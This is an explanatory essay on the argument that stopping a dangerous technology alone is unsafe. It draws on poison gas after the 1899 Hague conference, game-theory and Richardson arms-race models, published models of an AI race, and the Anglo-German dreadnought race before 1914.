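# Dangerous technologies that were judged too important to abandon, and what they suggest about AI

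## What is the argument that stopping alone is unsafe?

States and scientists have often kept building technologies they thought were dangerous because they expected a rival to build them anyway. The *racing argument* is the claim that a country must keep developing a dangerous technology because stopping alone would be more dangerous. Governments have used it to justify battleships, atomic and hydrogen bombs, missiles and biological weapons. Companies and governments now make the same argument about frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

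The argument is only against stopping alone, so someone who accepts it can still want every country to stop together. One of the first people to make it, a Russian colonel at a peace conference in 1899, wanted countries to do this. The same conference also considered poison gas, and over the next quarter century the case for gas grew into a complete racing argument.

### Poison gas, 1899 to 1925

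In May 1899, delegates of twenty-six governments met at The Hague, at Russia's invitation, to discuss limits on armaments and the laws of war. They considered a ban on projectiles that spread poisonous gas. Only the United States voted against it, and Britain voted in favour on condition that everyone else did.

Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate and a theorist of sea power, gave three reasons on the record for opposing a ban on gas shells. First, no gas shell was yet in practical use or had been adequately tested, so the delegates would be voting without knowing whether gas would decide battles, or would injure men more than was necessary to disable them. Second, people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and armed forces now used both without scruple. Third, every delegate accepted that a navy might sink an ironclad at midnight and leave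 four or five hundred men to drown, and Mahan saw no logic in showing special concern for men who choked on gas.

Mahan argued that a state should not agree to give up a weapon before it knows what the weapon does. This is not the racing argument, since he did not mention a rival and said that nobody yet had a gas shell. His army colleague, Captain William Crozier, stated the general American position that limits on military inventions would not make the world more peaceful.

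Of the delegates in 1899, Colonel Gilinsky of Russia came closest to making the racing argument, but he used it to support an agreement to limit arms. He proposed a five-year freeze on troop numbers and army budgets, pointing out that a country which thinks itself in danger will find it very hard to limit its own armaments without an international agreement. The conference unanimously judged the idea premature.

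The gas ban did pass, and in the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* the parties agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The ban bound them only in wars with each other, and it lapsed once a state outside the declaration joined the fighting. The United States did not join the declaration, so its entry into any such war would release the parties from the ban.

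The ban's wording failed before that clause mattered. It covered only projectiles, and at Ypres in April 1915 the German army released chlorine from canisters. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre, calls the attack technically allowable for that reason. A month later the British minister Harold Tennant conceded the point about the wording, though he thought it obvious that the ban was meant to stop the gas and not just one way of delivering it (Hansard, 1915). Crozier had warned the conference, in a debate on expanding bullets, that a designer could follow a rule about details of construction and still break its principle. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, armies released toxic chemicals at each other daily from April 1915 until the last day of the war.

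The United States entered the war in 1917 with almost no preparation for gas warfare. According to the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online, the American army relied at first on Britain and France for instructors, doctrine, protective equipment and shells, and even copied British field manuals. General John J. Pershing, who commanded that army in France, wrote in his final report that whether anyone would use gas in a future war was a matter of conjecture, but that its effect was "so deadly to the unprepared that we can never afford to neglect the question."

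Pershing's sentence contains the core of the racing argument. In 1925 a speaker in the Chemical Warfare Bulletin, a periodical of the US Army's gas service, gave a fuller version that included a rival, a penalty for coming second, and a reason to distrust agreements. He described a war between two nations of about equal power, only one of which had prepared for gas. That nation would certainly win if it used gas, he said, so it would be strongly tempted to do so. He called it "criminal neglect" for a nation to trust in a treaty and fail to prepare.

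The war only partly supports this speaker's argument. The first gas attack succeeded beyond what either side had expected, the kind of surprise he feared. But the fighting moved slowly enough for the Allies to develop a defence and then a large gas arsenal. They won even though they were slightly behind Germany in gas doctrine and tactics for most of the war. This does not refute him, because he described two nations equal in everything except gas, which the Allies and Germany were not. But it is a reason to be less confident than his word "certainly" implies.

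### The four premises

Taken apart, the argument has four premises:

1. The rival is building it.
2. The rival will go on whatever we do.
3. Coming second is worse than the danger of both building.
4. No agreement that can be checked is available in time.

The argument needs all four premises. If the rival is not building the weapon, we cannot come second. If the rival would stop when we stop, we would not be stopping alone. If coming second is bearable but both sides having the weapon is not, it is better to come second. And if a workable agreement is on offer, we have an option besides racing and stopping alone.

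The premise that a rival is building the technology can be checked against budgets, factories, tests, the movements of specialists and, years later, the archives. It is false if the archives show no programme, or only a small one that had already stalled. A government can be wrong about its rival and still have judged reasonably on what it knew, so each historical case requires asking both whether the premise was true and whether it was reasonable to believe. For gas, the premise was false in 1899 if Mahan had his facts right. By early 1915 it was weakly true, since France had experimented with tear gas grenades, though these were a much milder weapon than a cloud of chlorine. Lamberth and Scharre think the French experiments may have been part of Germany's motive.

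It is much harder to find out whether the rival would have gone on regardless, because nobody can observe what a government would have done. The best evidence comes from occasions when one side slowed down and the other had time to react. A rival's internal papers are the next best source. They support the premise if officials wanted the weapon for reasons of their own, and undermine it if officials defended their programme mainly by pointing to ours.

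The Hague votes are a small piece of such evidence. Most governments were ready to stop building warships with rams if everyone else did, and the plan failed because Germany, Austria-Hungary, Denmark, and Sweden and Norway declined. The willing majority would plainly not have gone on "whatever we do". Britain set the same condition when it voted on gas. But it joined the gas declaration in August 1907 (UK Foreign Office, *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague*, 1907) while the United States was still outside it, so a government's stated condition is not always its real one.

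The bombing of cities is a harsher case. Germany and Britain both entered the Second World War hoping to spare cities, and for a while each held back as long as the other did. In August 1940, as Lamberth and Scharre recount, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler began the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Each side's conduct depended on the other's, so the premise was false while the restraint lasted, but this gave neither side much safety.

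The premise that coming second is worse needs two estimates. The first is the loss to a country that lets a rival get ahead. History can help here by showing how much latecomers suffered, how fast they caught up and whether there was a defence. The second is the danger when both sides have the technology, from accidents, from its use in war and from its spread to others. This second estimate is easy to skip. The speaker of 1925 compared a prepared nation with an unprepared one, but the premise requires comparing being unprepared with fighting a war in which both sides use gas, like the one Europe had recently fought. Game theorists represent such comparisons as payoffs, and the order of the payoffs determines whether racing is rational.

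In 1899 Auguste Beernaert of Belgium, president of the committee on armaments, asked the right question about agreements: how were the delegates to fix the size of each army, and how would anyone verify it? A premise about agreements is false if the rival would have signed a workable one and each side could have checked compliance before the weapon was ready. Formal inspection is only one way to check. Lamberth and Scharre note that the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence to check several treaties, and that the bans on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines require openness about stockpiles but no formal inspections.

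The absence of an agreement is poor evidence that none was possible, because governments that expect to fail do not try, and some help to cause the failure. The Hague delegates voted on banning automatic rifles, which no army had yet adopted. Nine states favoured a ban, six opposed it and six abstained. Russia was the only great power in favour. The United States, Britain and Germany all voted no, and a government that votes against an agreement is in a poor position to claim later that none was possible. Advocates of preparedness blamed the failure on their opponents' lack of a method. An editorial in the Chemical Warfare Bulletin of February 1925 described a meeting in Washington of nine hundred women from nine national organisations, who concluded that war could and should be outlawed but who, the editor remarked, "had no cure to present". He was right in the narrow sense that outlawing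 something does not provide a way to check that it has stopped.

Even when all four premises hold, they show only that a country should not stop alone, not that it should go as fast as it can, use the weapon, or stop looking for a treaty. Pershing asked only that the army not neglect the question of gas. An army with good masks and a small research programme would have met that standard while staying far from a full race.

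### Arms races, security dilemmas and unilateral restraint

An *arms race* is a competitive buildup of weapons between rivals, in which each responds to what the other has or is thought to have. Governments rarely see a rival's arsenal, so they have to respond to an estimate of it. The gas war fits this definition on a small scale. French tear gas grenades came first, then German chlorine, then Allied gas.

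Such a race can arise from the *security dilemma*, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. A state takes steps to protect itself, the steps make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind, even though neither wants to attack. Suppose a country issues gas masks to all its soldiers. It may fear a gas attack, but masks would also let its soldiers advance behind their own gas, and a neighbour cannot tell which purpose they serve. A prudent neighbour will therefore order masks too, and perhaps gas.

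In 1978 Robert Jervis, another political scientist, explained what makes the security dilemma severe. It is worst when attacking is easier than defending and offensive weapons look like defensive ones, and mild when both conditions are reversed. Some arms races don't come from a security dilemma, because some states arm for conquest and would keep arming even if their neighbours were harmless.

The claim that the rival will continue whatever we do is plausible if the rival is a would-be conqueror. In a security dilemma it may well be false, because the rival is arming partly in response to us. The two cases can look the same from outside, and a government that mistakes a frightened rival for a greedy one will help create the race it feared.

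*Unilateral restraint* means stopping or slowing without a promise that the rival will do the same. During the First World War, Germany recalled its sawback bayonet, which had saw teeth along the back edge, though no agreement required it to. The political scientist James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and concluded, as quoted by Lamberth and Scharre, "Unilateral restraint is rare." Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, though democracies were somewhat more likely to keep to a treaty that an enemy had broken.

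Morrow's finding is good evidence that states seldom hold back alone in war, but weaker evidence that holding back is unsafe. Leaders who believe the racing argument will rarely test it by holding back, so restraint would be rare even if the argument were wrong. His cases also concern wartime conduct, whereas states usually decide whether to build a new weapon in peacetime, when they have more time to correct a mistake.

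### Two claims that are not the racing argument

People who defend a dangerous technology often say that someone will build it anyway. This forecast leaves open who should build it. General William Sibert, the first director of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, made a sweeping version of the claim after the war, saying history proved that nobody had ever discarded an effective weapon before it was obsolete. The word "effective" makes this rule hard to refute, because a defender can say that any weapon a state gives up was not effective enough. Taken at face value, the rule has counterexamples, or at least hard cases, such as blinding lasers, which states banned before armies came to depend on them. That ban has so far held.

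A person can believe the forecast that a technology is coming and still reject the racing argument that stopping alone is unsafe. Someone in 1914 might have been sure that gas was coming and also sure that a latecomer could borrow masks and manuals from its allies, as the Americans later did. Gilinsky believed the reverse, that no threatened country could easily stop alone but all of them could stop together, so the growth of armaments was not inevitable. The forecast also tends to appeal to individuals. A chemist who says "if I refuse, they will hire someone else" is usually talking about colleagues in the same country, and may well be right about them, but this doesn't show what a foreign rival would do.

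The other claim is that the technology is too useful to give up. Lamberth and Scharre think usefulness explains much of the record. States have broadly renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are worth more to them. This reason for keeping a weapon applies even if no rival has it. Pershing's position was nearly the reverse. He left open whether anyone would ever use gas again, but still thought it reckless to be unready. An officer could think gas was a terrible weapon, wish that nobody had it, and still keep a stock because others did.

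Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate at The Hague, defended Britain's freedom to use expanding bullets, such as the Dum Dum made at an arsenal near Calcutta, solely on the grounds that they were useful. He said the fully jacketed bullet of the army's rifle did not stop a charging man. In one of Britain's small wars in India, he said, a man hit by five of them had walked a considerable distance to the English hospital to have his wounds dressed. He did not argue that a rival was making expanding bullets or that Britain would fall behind. In 1907 Britain accepted the ban on expanding bullets on the same day as the ban on gas. It gave up less than it might seem, because the ban would apply only in wars between the states that joined it, as a Dutch delegate had already explained to the British. The ban would not cover the colonial wars for which Ardagh wanted the bullet.

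## When is it rational to keep racing?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to test the racing argument. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or pause. Both may pause, both may race, or one may race while the other pauses.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with our rank first and the rival's second.

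| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We pause** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **We race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to race or pause, and each scores the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If one side pauses, the other gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If one side races, the other gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had paused. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) counts this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, as one of the two main tools for understanding arms races.

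In a *stag hunt*, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to hold back, and to race if it does not. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We pause** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **We race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that racing against a rival that has paused is now worse than pausing with it. Neither side therefore gains by breaking a mutual pause. But if both are already racing, stopping alone doesn't help either of them, so they can stay stuck in a race that neither wants.

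In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause is not enough, because each side gains by breaking it even when it is certain that the other will keep it. The pause has to be enforced with a penalty large enough to make racing worse than pausing. If no higher authority can impose that penalty, rivals can threaten to resume racing themselves, but this works only if they would notice cheating before the cheater had won. In a stag hunt, each side wants to pause if it sees the other pausing, so the two sides need trust and information. *Verification*, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, helps in both games, but in a stag hunt it may be enough by itself.

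The argument for racing is strongest in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival will keep racing whatever we do. In a stag hunt, the rival would stop if it expected us to stop, though a country that doubts its rival will stop may still be right to race.

Researchers disagree about which game-theory model describes the AI race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics of a moratorium see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by continuing even if all would gain from stopping. Katzke and Futerman, whom the paper cites, call the race a trust dilemma because racing raises the risk of both great-power war and loss of control over AI. The two sides disagree largely about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race.

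### A worked example

The following numbers are only illustrative. Winning the race is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. If both countries pause, each gets 0.5. A catastrophe is worth −C to both countries, whichever one causes it. If C is 2, the drop from losing to catastrophe is twice as large as the drop from winning to losing.

A country that races alone wins 90% of the time, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both countries race, each wins half the time and the risk is 25%. A catastrophe also destroys the prize, so the lone racer's expected payoff is 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C, or 0.765 − 0.15C. The same method gives the other cells in the table, which shows only our payoffs because the rival's mirror them.

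| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We pause** | 0.5 | 0.085 − 0.15C |
| **We race** | 0.765 − 0.15C | 0.375 − 0.25C |

If the rival pauses, we should race when C is below about 1.8, because 0.765 − 0.15C is then more than 0.5. If the rival races, we should race when C is below 2.9, because 0.375 − 0.25C is then more than 0.085 − 0.15C.

So below about 1.8 racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 1.8 and 2.9 the best choice is to copy the rival, and the game is a stag hunt. Above 2.9 pausing is better even if the rival races. One value from each range shows the pattern:

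| C | Both pause | We race alone | Both race | We pause alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.125 | −0.065 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.465 | −0.125 | −0.215 | Stag hunt |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.165 | −0.625 | −0.515 | Pausing dominates |

The example also shows how large a penalty, or how much trust, would make pausing rational. At C = 1, a country gains 0.115 by racing against a pauser and 0.19 by racing against a racer, so a guaranteed penalty of 0.2 would make pausing the better choice in both cases. At C = 2, no penalty is necessary, but a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 72% likely to pause. At C = 2.5, a 27% chance is enough. Two governments in the same stag hunt can therefore need very different amounts of trust, depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

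The figure of 2.9 is based on a second racer adding ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If it added five, pausing alone would not make sense until C passed 6.3. If it added nothing, a country facing a racing rival would gain 0.34 by joining in, however terrible the catastrophe, because staying out would not make the catastrophe any less likely. This is the strongest argument for racing to build very dangerous technologies. An opponent has to show that a second racer makes catastrophe more likely, for example because either of two hurried programmes could fail or because each takes more risks when the other is close.

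### Richardson's equations

The games above happen once, whereas countries usually build up arms over years. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe this process in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of two countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those arms grow. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure "fatigue", or how much each country's own arms slow its further arming. The constants g and h represent the two countries' grievances, and each is negative if that country is content.

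The two countries settle at a steady level of arms if fatigue outweighs reaction (ab > kl), but arms can grow without limit if ab < kl. Suppose a and b are 1 and both grievances are 10. If k and l are 0.5, both countries stop at 20. At that level, each country's grievance adds 10, its reaction to the other adds 10, and its fatigue subtracts 20. If k and l are 1.2, reaction always exceeds fatigue and the growth never stops.

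Under these equations, even two contented countries can end up in an arms race if each reacts strongly to the other's arms and both start with enough to alarm each other. This is a mathematical version of the security dilemma. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson's suspicion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness".

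Richardson's equations don't show whether a government ought to race. Smith recounts that Richardson called them "a description of what people would do if they did not stop to think", and they don't account for a government that decides to hold back. If a country disarms completely while its rival stays armed, the equations predict that it will start rearming at once unless its contentment outweighs its fear.

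Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War, using the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson 1938) redefined x, which had meant arms alone, as threats minus co-operation, such as trade and travel. Richardson assumed that the two alliances behaved alike, with k = l and a = b, and added their equations together. If the model was right, plotting the yearly rise in total spending against the total would give a straight line. The fitted line has a slope of about 0.73 and reaches zero at a total of about £195 million.

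| Years | Average total (£ million) | Actual rise | Rise on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1910–11 | 209.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| 1912–13 | 263.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

The slope is an estimate of k − a, and it is positive, so the race was unstable. Richardson read the £195 million as the amount of military spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. The alliances spent £199 million in 1909, and the excess over £195 million then more than doubled each year, reaching £94 million in 1913. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson as "incredulous about the marvelously good fit", though he could find no simple mistake.

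The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Richardson had only four points and could choose both the slope and the position of the line. More seriously, he wanted to detect whether each alliance was reacting to the other, and adding their spending together hid this. Total spending would follow much the same curve if each alliance had armed for domestic reasons and ignored the other. More generally, Smith points out that steady exponential growth can come from a military industry inside each country, or from both countries responding to a third.

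Later researchers tested directly whether one country's arms predict changes in the other's. Smith, who co-wrote a survey of this work, reports that most surveys find limited evidence of stable equations like Richardson's. Military spending by India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997 showed more signs of action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both became nuclear powers.

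These tests can't easily settle the matter. The results change with the measure of spending, the exchange rate and the other variables a researcher includes, and Smith warns that someone can keep adjusting these until the data confirm what they already believed. Spending is also a poor measure of a race for one new weapon, because a small secret programme may hardly affect the budget. So the weak results don't show that rivals ignore each other. Evidence that rivals did ignore each other would support the argument for racing in one way, since the rival would continue whatever we did. But it would also weaken the argument, because a government whose spending didn't respond to its rival could hardly say that the rival had forced it to race.

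### Models of an AI race

In Richardson's model, countries grow more heavily armed, but there is no finish line. Models of AI races usually include one, because the first country or company to build a very powerful system might gain a lasting lead.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

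A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The quantity e, called *enmity*, is the payoff a team loses if a rival succeeds instead. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures the same thing as C in the worked example, on a different scale: e = 1/(1 + C).

When two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and neither knows even its own capability, the formulas surprisingly give no risk of disaster. Each team thinks it has an even chance of winning, and the small advantage it could gain by cutting safety is not worth the danger of winning with an unsafe system.

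If each team knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster is 33%. Teams that know they are weak cut safety to make up for it. If each team knows both capabilities, the risk rises to 42%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to give up safety to stay in front. With a lead of 0.3, for example, it sets its safety at only 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster.

But secrecy is not always safer. If enmity falls to 0.26 (a C of about 2.9), the risk is about 13% when each team knows only its own capability and 12% when both know everything. Lowering enmity reduces the danger much more than secrecy could, except under complete ignorance, which real laboratories can't easily arrange. Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Andrew Park note in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) that a state may also invest too much in capability if it overestimates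 its rival, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

This is in tension with the stag hunt, where information is part of the solution, but the two cases involve different kinds of information. Learning that a rival is willing to pause makes it safer to pause, while learning that a rival is only a month behind can make the leader in a race cut its safety tests. If someone could design an inspection that revealed a rival's intentions but not its progress, it would avoid this problem.

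In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, instead models states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned how to use it more safely.

A trailing state's option to wait changes how the closeness of a race affects the danger. When enmity is high and the trailing state is nearly as capable as the leader, it will gamble on a technology it does not yet understand. Catching up lets it compete without that gamble, so the shared danger falls. But when enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is not very capable, it stays out until it catches up, and catching up then raises the danger. Holding a rival back, for example by denying it equipment, could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how high enmity is and how far behind the rival remains.

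*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the danger, or even increase it, because states become more willing to use it. In the worked example, the two countries are in a stag hunt at C = 2, and if they trust each other they pause and face no risk. If safety research then cuts the risks of racing by a third, to 10% when one country races and about 17% when both do, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Two countries that had been safe end up in a race with a 17% risk of catastrophe. The same research would have helped if they were already racing, because it would have reduced their risk from 25% to 17%.

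An agreement can also reward a rival for holding back. *The IAEA Solution*, another model of technology races, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement if each side values what it receives more than what it could gain by breaking away.

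### A model with the option to pause

Roussel and colleagues added a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

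In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. The result depends on the leader's capability gap, the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (again called C) and uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build it. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if the winner takes all. From these assumptions the paper derives four "worlds".

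| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both states race, because each fears the other's lead more than a catastrophe. |
| Trust | Both pausing and both racing are stable, as in a stag hunt. |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it. |
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause, because a catastrophe would cost too much. |

The paper's formulas put two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty in Preemption when C is below about 1.6, in Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. If uncertainty doubles, the boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, since a state has less reason to rush when speed is less certain to win.

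A clear lead removes the Trust world. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning on equal terms, both states race when C is below about 1.4. Between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses while the other state races, and above 3.6 both pause. In the middle range, the state that is behind does better by racing even if it fully trusts the leader to pause, so getting it to pause would take a penalty or a payment, not just better diplomacy.

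The upper boundary of 8.9 for equal states is much higher than the 2.9 in the worked example. In the paper's model, only the winner's safety level affects the risk, so a second racer adds little to it: the risk is 15% if both states race and about 12% if only one does. A state that pauses alone gives up most of its chance of winning but removes only a small part of the risk.

The 15% is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues derive from surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction in these surveys are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of respondents in the largest one gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of that magnitude. None of these figures measures the risk a state would run by racing instead of pausing. The 15% also enters the model twice, because a racing state gains speed in proportion to the safety it gives up. If the figure were 5%, racing would dominate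 up to a C of about 2.9 instead of 1.6, but pausing would dominate from about 5.2 instead of 8.9.

A "pause" in this model is also closer to *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances without stopping it, than to a ban. When both states pause, one of them still wins, safely. A real moratorium would postpone the benefits as well as the dangers, so an impatient government might value it at less than a pause is worth in the model.

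Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control would do serious harm, and that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a 2023 summit in Britain, and the safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that concern has grown. But C is a ratio, and concern about falling behind may have grown too, so a government that fears both more than before may still be on the same side of the boundary.

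### What the models leave out

All these models treat a country or a company as one actor with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians within a state also compete with one another, and that a party facing an election may choose something that harms the country later. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, went further. He called the action-reaction account of arms races "at least highly dubious" and thought that domestic forces drove each country's armaments policy. Factions also make trust harder. Even if a leader sincerely promises to pause, a rival that needs 72% confidence must consider whether the next leader will keep the promise.

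Misperception can start a race even when both governments have the same preferences. Suppose both put C at 2, so each would pause if it trusted the other, but each believes the other puts C at 1. Each then expects the other to race whatever happens, so its best reply is to race too. When each sees the other racing, it will take this as proof of its mistaken belief.

Such mistakes may be especially easy to make with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it was ahead.

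The payoffs are even harder to know. C depends on the value of winning, the harm from losing and the harm from a catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody can measure any of these in advance. The other numbers affect the decision just as much. If a lone racer in the worked example won 70% of the time instead of 90%, the boundaries would fall from about 1.8 and 2.9 to about 0.6 and 1.2. A government that put C at 1.5 should race if the right figure is 90% and pause if it is 70%, but it would have to choose before anyone could know which figure was right.

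## How did the battleship race before 1914 start, and what ended it?

Britain and Germany had to make such a choice about battleships before 1914, each with poor estimates of what the other could build. The race began when Germany's navy secretary, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, persuaded the Reichstag, the German parliament, to pass laws in 1898 and 1900 funding a fleet that would eventually have two large warships for every three British ones. Bönker (2015) explains in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* that Tirpitz wanted a fleet that, though smaller than the Royal Navy, had a fighting chance in the North Sea, so that Britain would have to accept Germany as an equal world power.

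Britain was slow to respond to Germany's naval buildup. Its naval planners worried more about France and Russia until well after 1906, so they did not design HMS Dreadnought mainly with Germany in mind.

### HMS Dreadnought

Britain laid down HMS Dreadnought in October 1905 and launched her the following February. Earlier battleships usually had four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones, while Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns. Her steam turbines also made her faster than any other battleship. She made every older battleship second-rate, and Britain had more of those than any other country. A rival with few old ships lost less and could start the new competition almost level with Britain.

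Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, expected other countries to build such ships anyway, with good reason. In March 1905 the American Congress authorised two battleships with eight 12-inch guns each. In May Japan laid down one designed to carry twelve, though a shortage meant its builders had to fit guns of different sizes. If the old British fleet was going to lose its value in any case, it made sense for Britain to move first.

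It is harder to say how much this motivated Fisher. He also thought that guns of a single size would be easier to aim at long range, and he had won his post in 1904 by promising to save money. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, warns that Fisher chose his arguments to suit the circumstances, so his statements can't settle the question.

Fisher was right that somebody would build such ships, but it might have been the United States, which was not Britain's rival in the North Sea, or Japan, which was Britain's ally. Germany laid down its first dreadnoughts, the name for all ships of the new type, in the summer of 1907, and nobody can say how soon it would have done so if the first had been American. Britain could probably have waited safely, because its yards had long been so much faster than anyone else's that it could start a ship later than a rival and still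 finish first. But moving first did give Britain an advantage, because many German building slips were too small for the new ships and Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal, which linked its two coasts.

### Programmes and restraint

The table shows how many dreadnoughts and battle cruisers (faster ships with big guns but thinner armour) each government put in its programme for each financial year. It leaves out ships paid for by British dominions and colonies. The German figure for 1906–07 includes the Blücher, an armoured cruiser with smaller guns.

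| Programme | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |

Britain laid down fewer large ships from 1906 to 1909 partly as an experiment. The previous government had planned four a year, and the Liberals, who took office in December 1905, cut this in the hope that other countries would do the same. In July 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told the Commons that the experiment had failed (Hansard). He said that over three years Britain had laid down eight large ships and Germany eleven.

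This partly supports the premise that a rival will go on whatever we do. A government that fixes its building rate by law years ahead, as Germany's did, comes close to promising that it will. But Britain's restraint was a weak test of the premise, because Britain kept building and already had a large lead. Tirpitz also wanted a fleet that was a fixed share of British strength, so a smaller British programme brought his target closer.

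### The scare of 1909

Britain then followed the two-power standard, which held that its navy should have more modern battleships than the next two navies combined. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, had assumed that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. In early 1909 it calculated that Germany would have 17 by then and thought that 21 was possible, but Germany had ten when that date came.

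The scare rested on real evidence. In October 1908 Captain Herbert Heath, the British naval attaché in Berlin, reported that Germany had placed contracts for two battleships six months early. The Admiralty wanted confirmation and turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms firm Vickers. In February 1909 the Schichau shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it. From there he saw the keel of a large battleship on a slip, although the contract was not due until April. Dawson also reported that the arms firm Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, which was used in armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. That was roughly what all the main British arms firms together used in a year.

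Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised the contracts for two ships early. He said he did it to get a better price, and that if a yard started work early to avoid dismissing its men, that was the yard's own decision. The Admiralty did not believe him, and it wrongly inferred that ships started early would be finished early. Neither ship entered service ahead of schedule. The director of naval intelligence, Captain Slade, thought Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish each in two and a half to three years. As Seligmann shows, German yards needed 36 to 40 months, because the navy made hasty design changes and the firms with a monopoly on armour delivered it late. British visitors had seen the excellent workshops but not these delays.

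The Admiralty had also heard an innocent explanation. Heath's predecessor, Philip Dumas, later said he had told Fisher in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to keep their yards busy during a slump. Ten days after meeting Dumas, Fisher gave McKenna nearly the same explanation. The Admiralty's error was understandable, as Seligmann says, because Tirpitz had previously denied placing early orders. But the officials chose the worst interpretation of each report.

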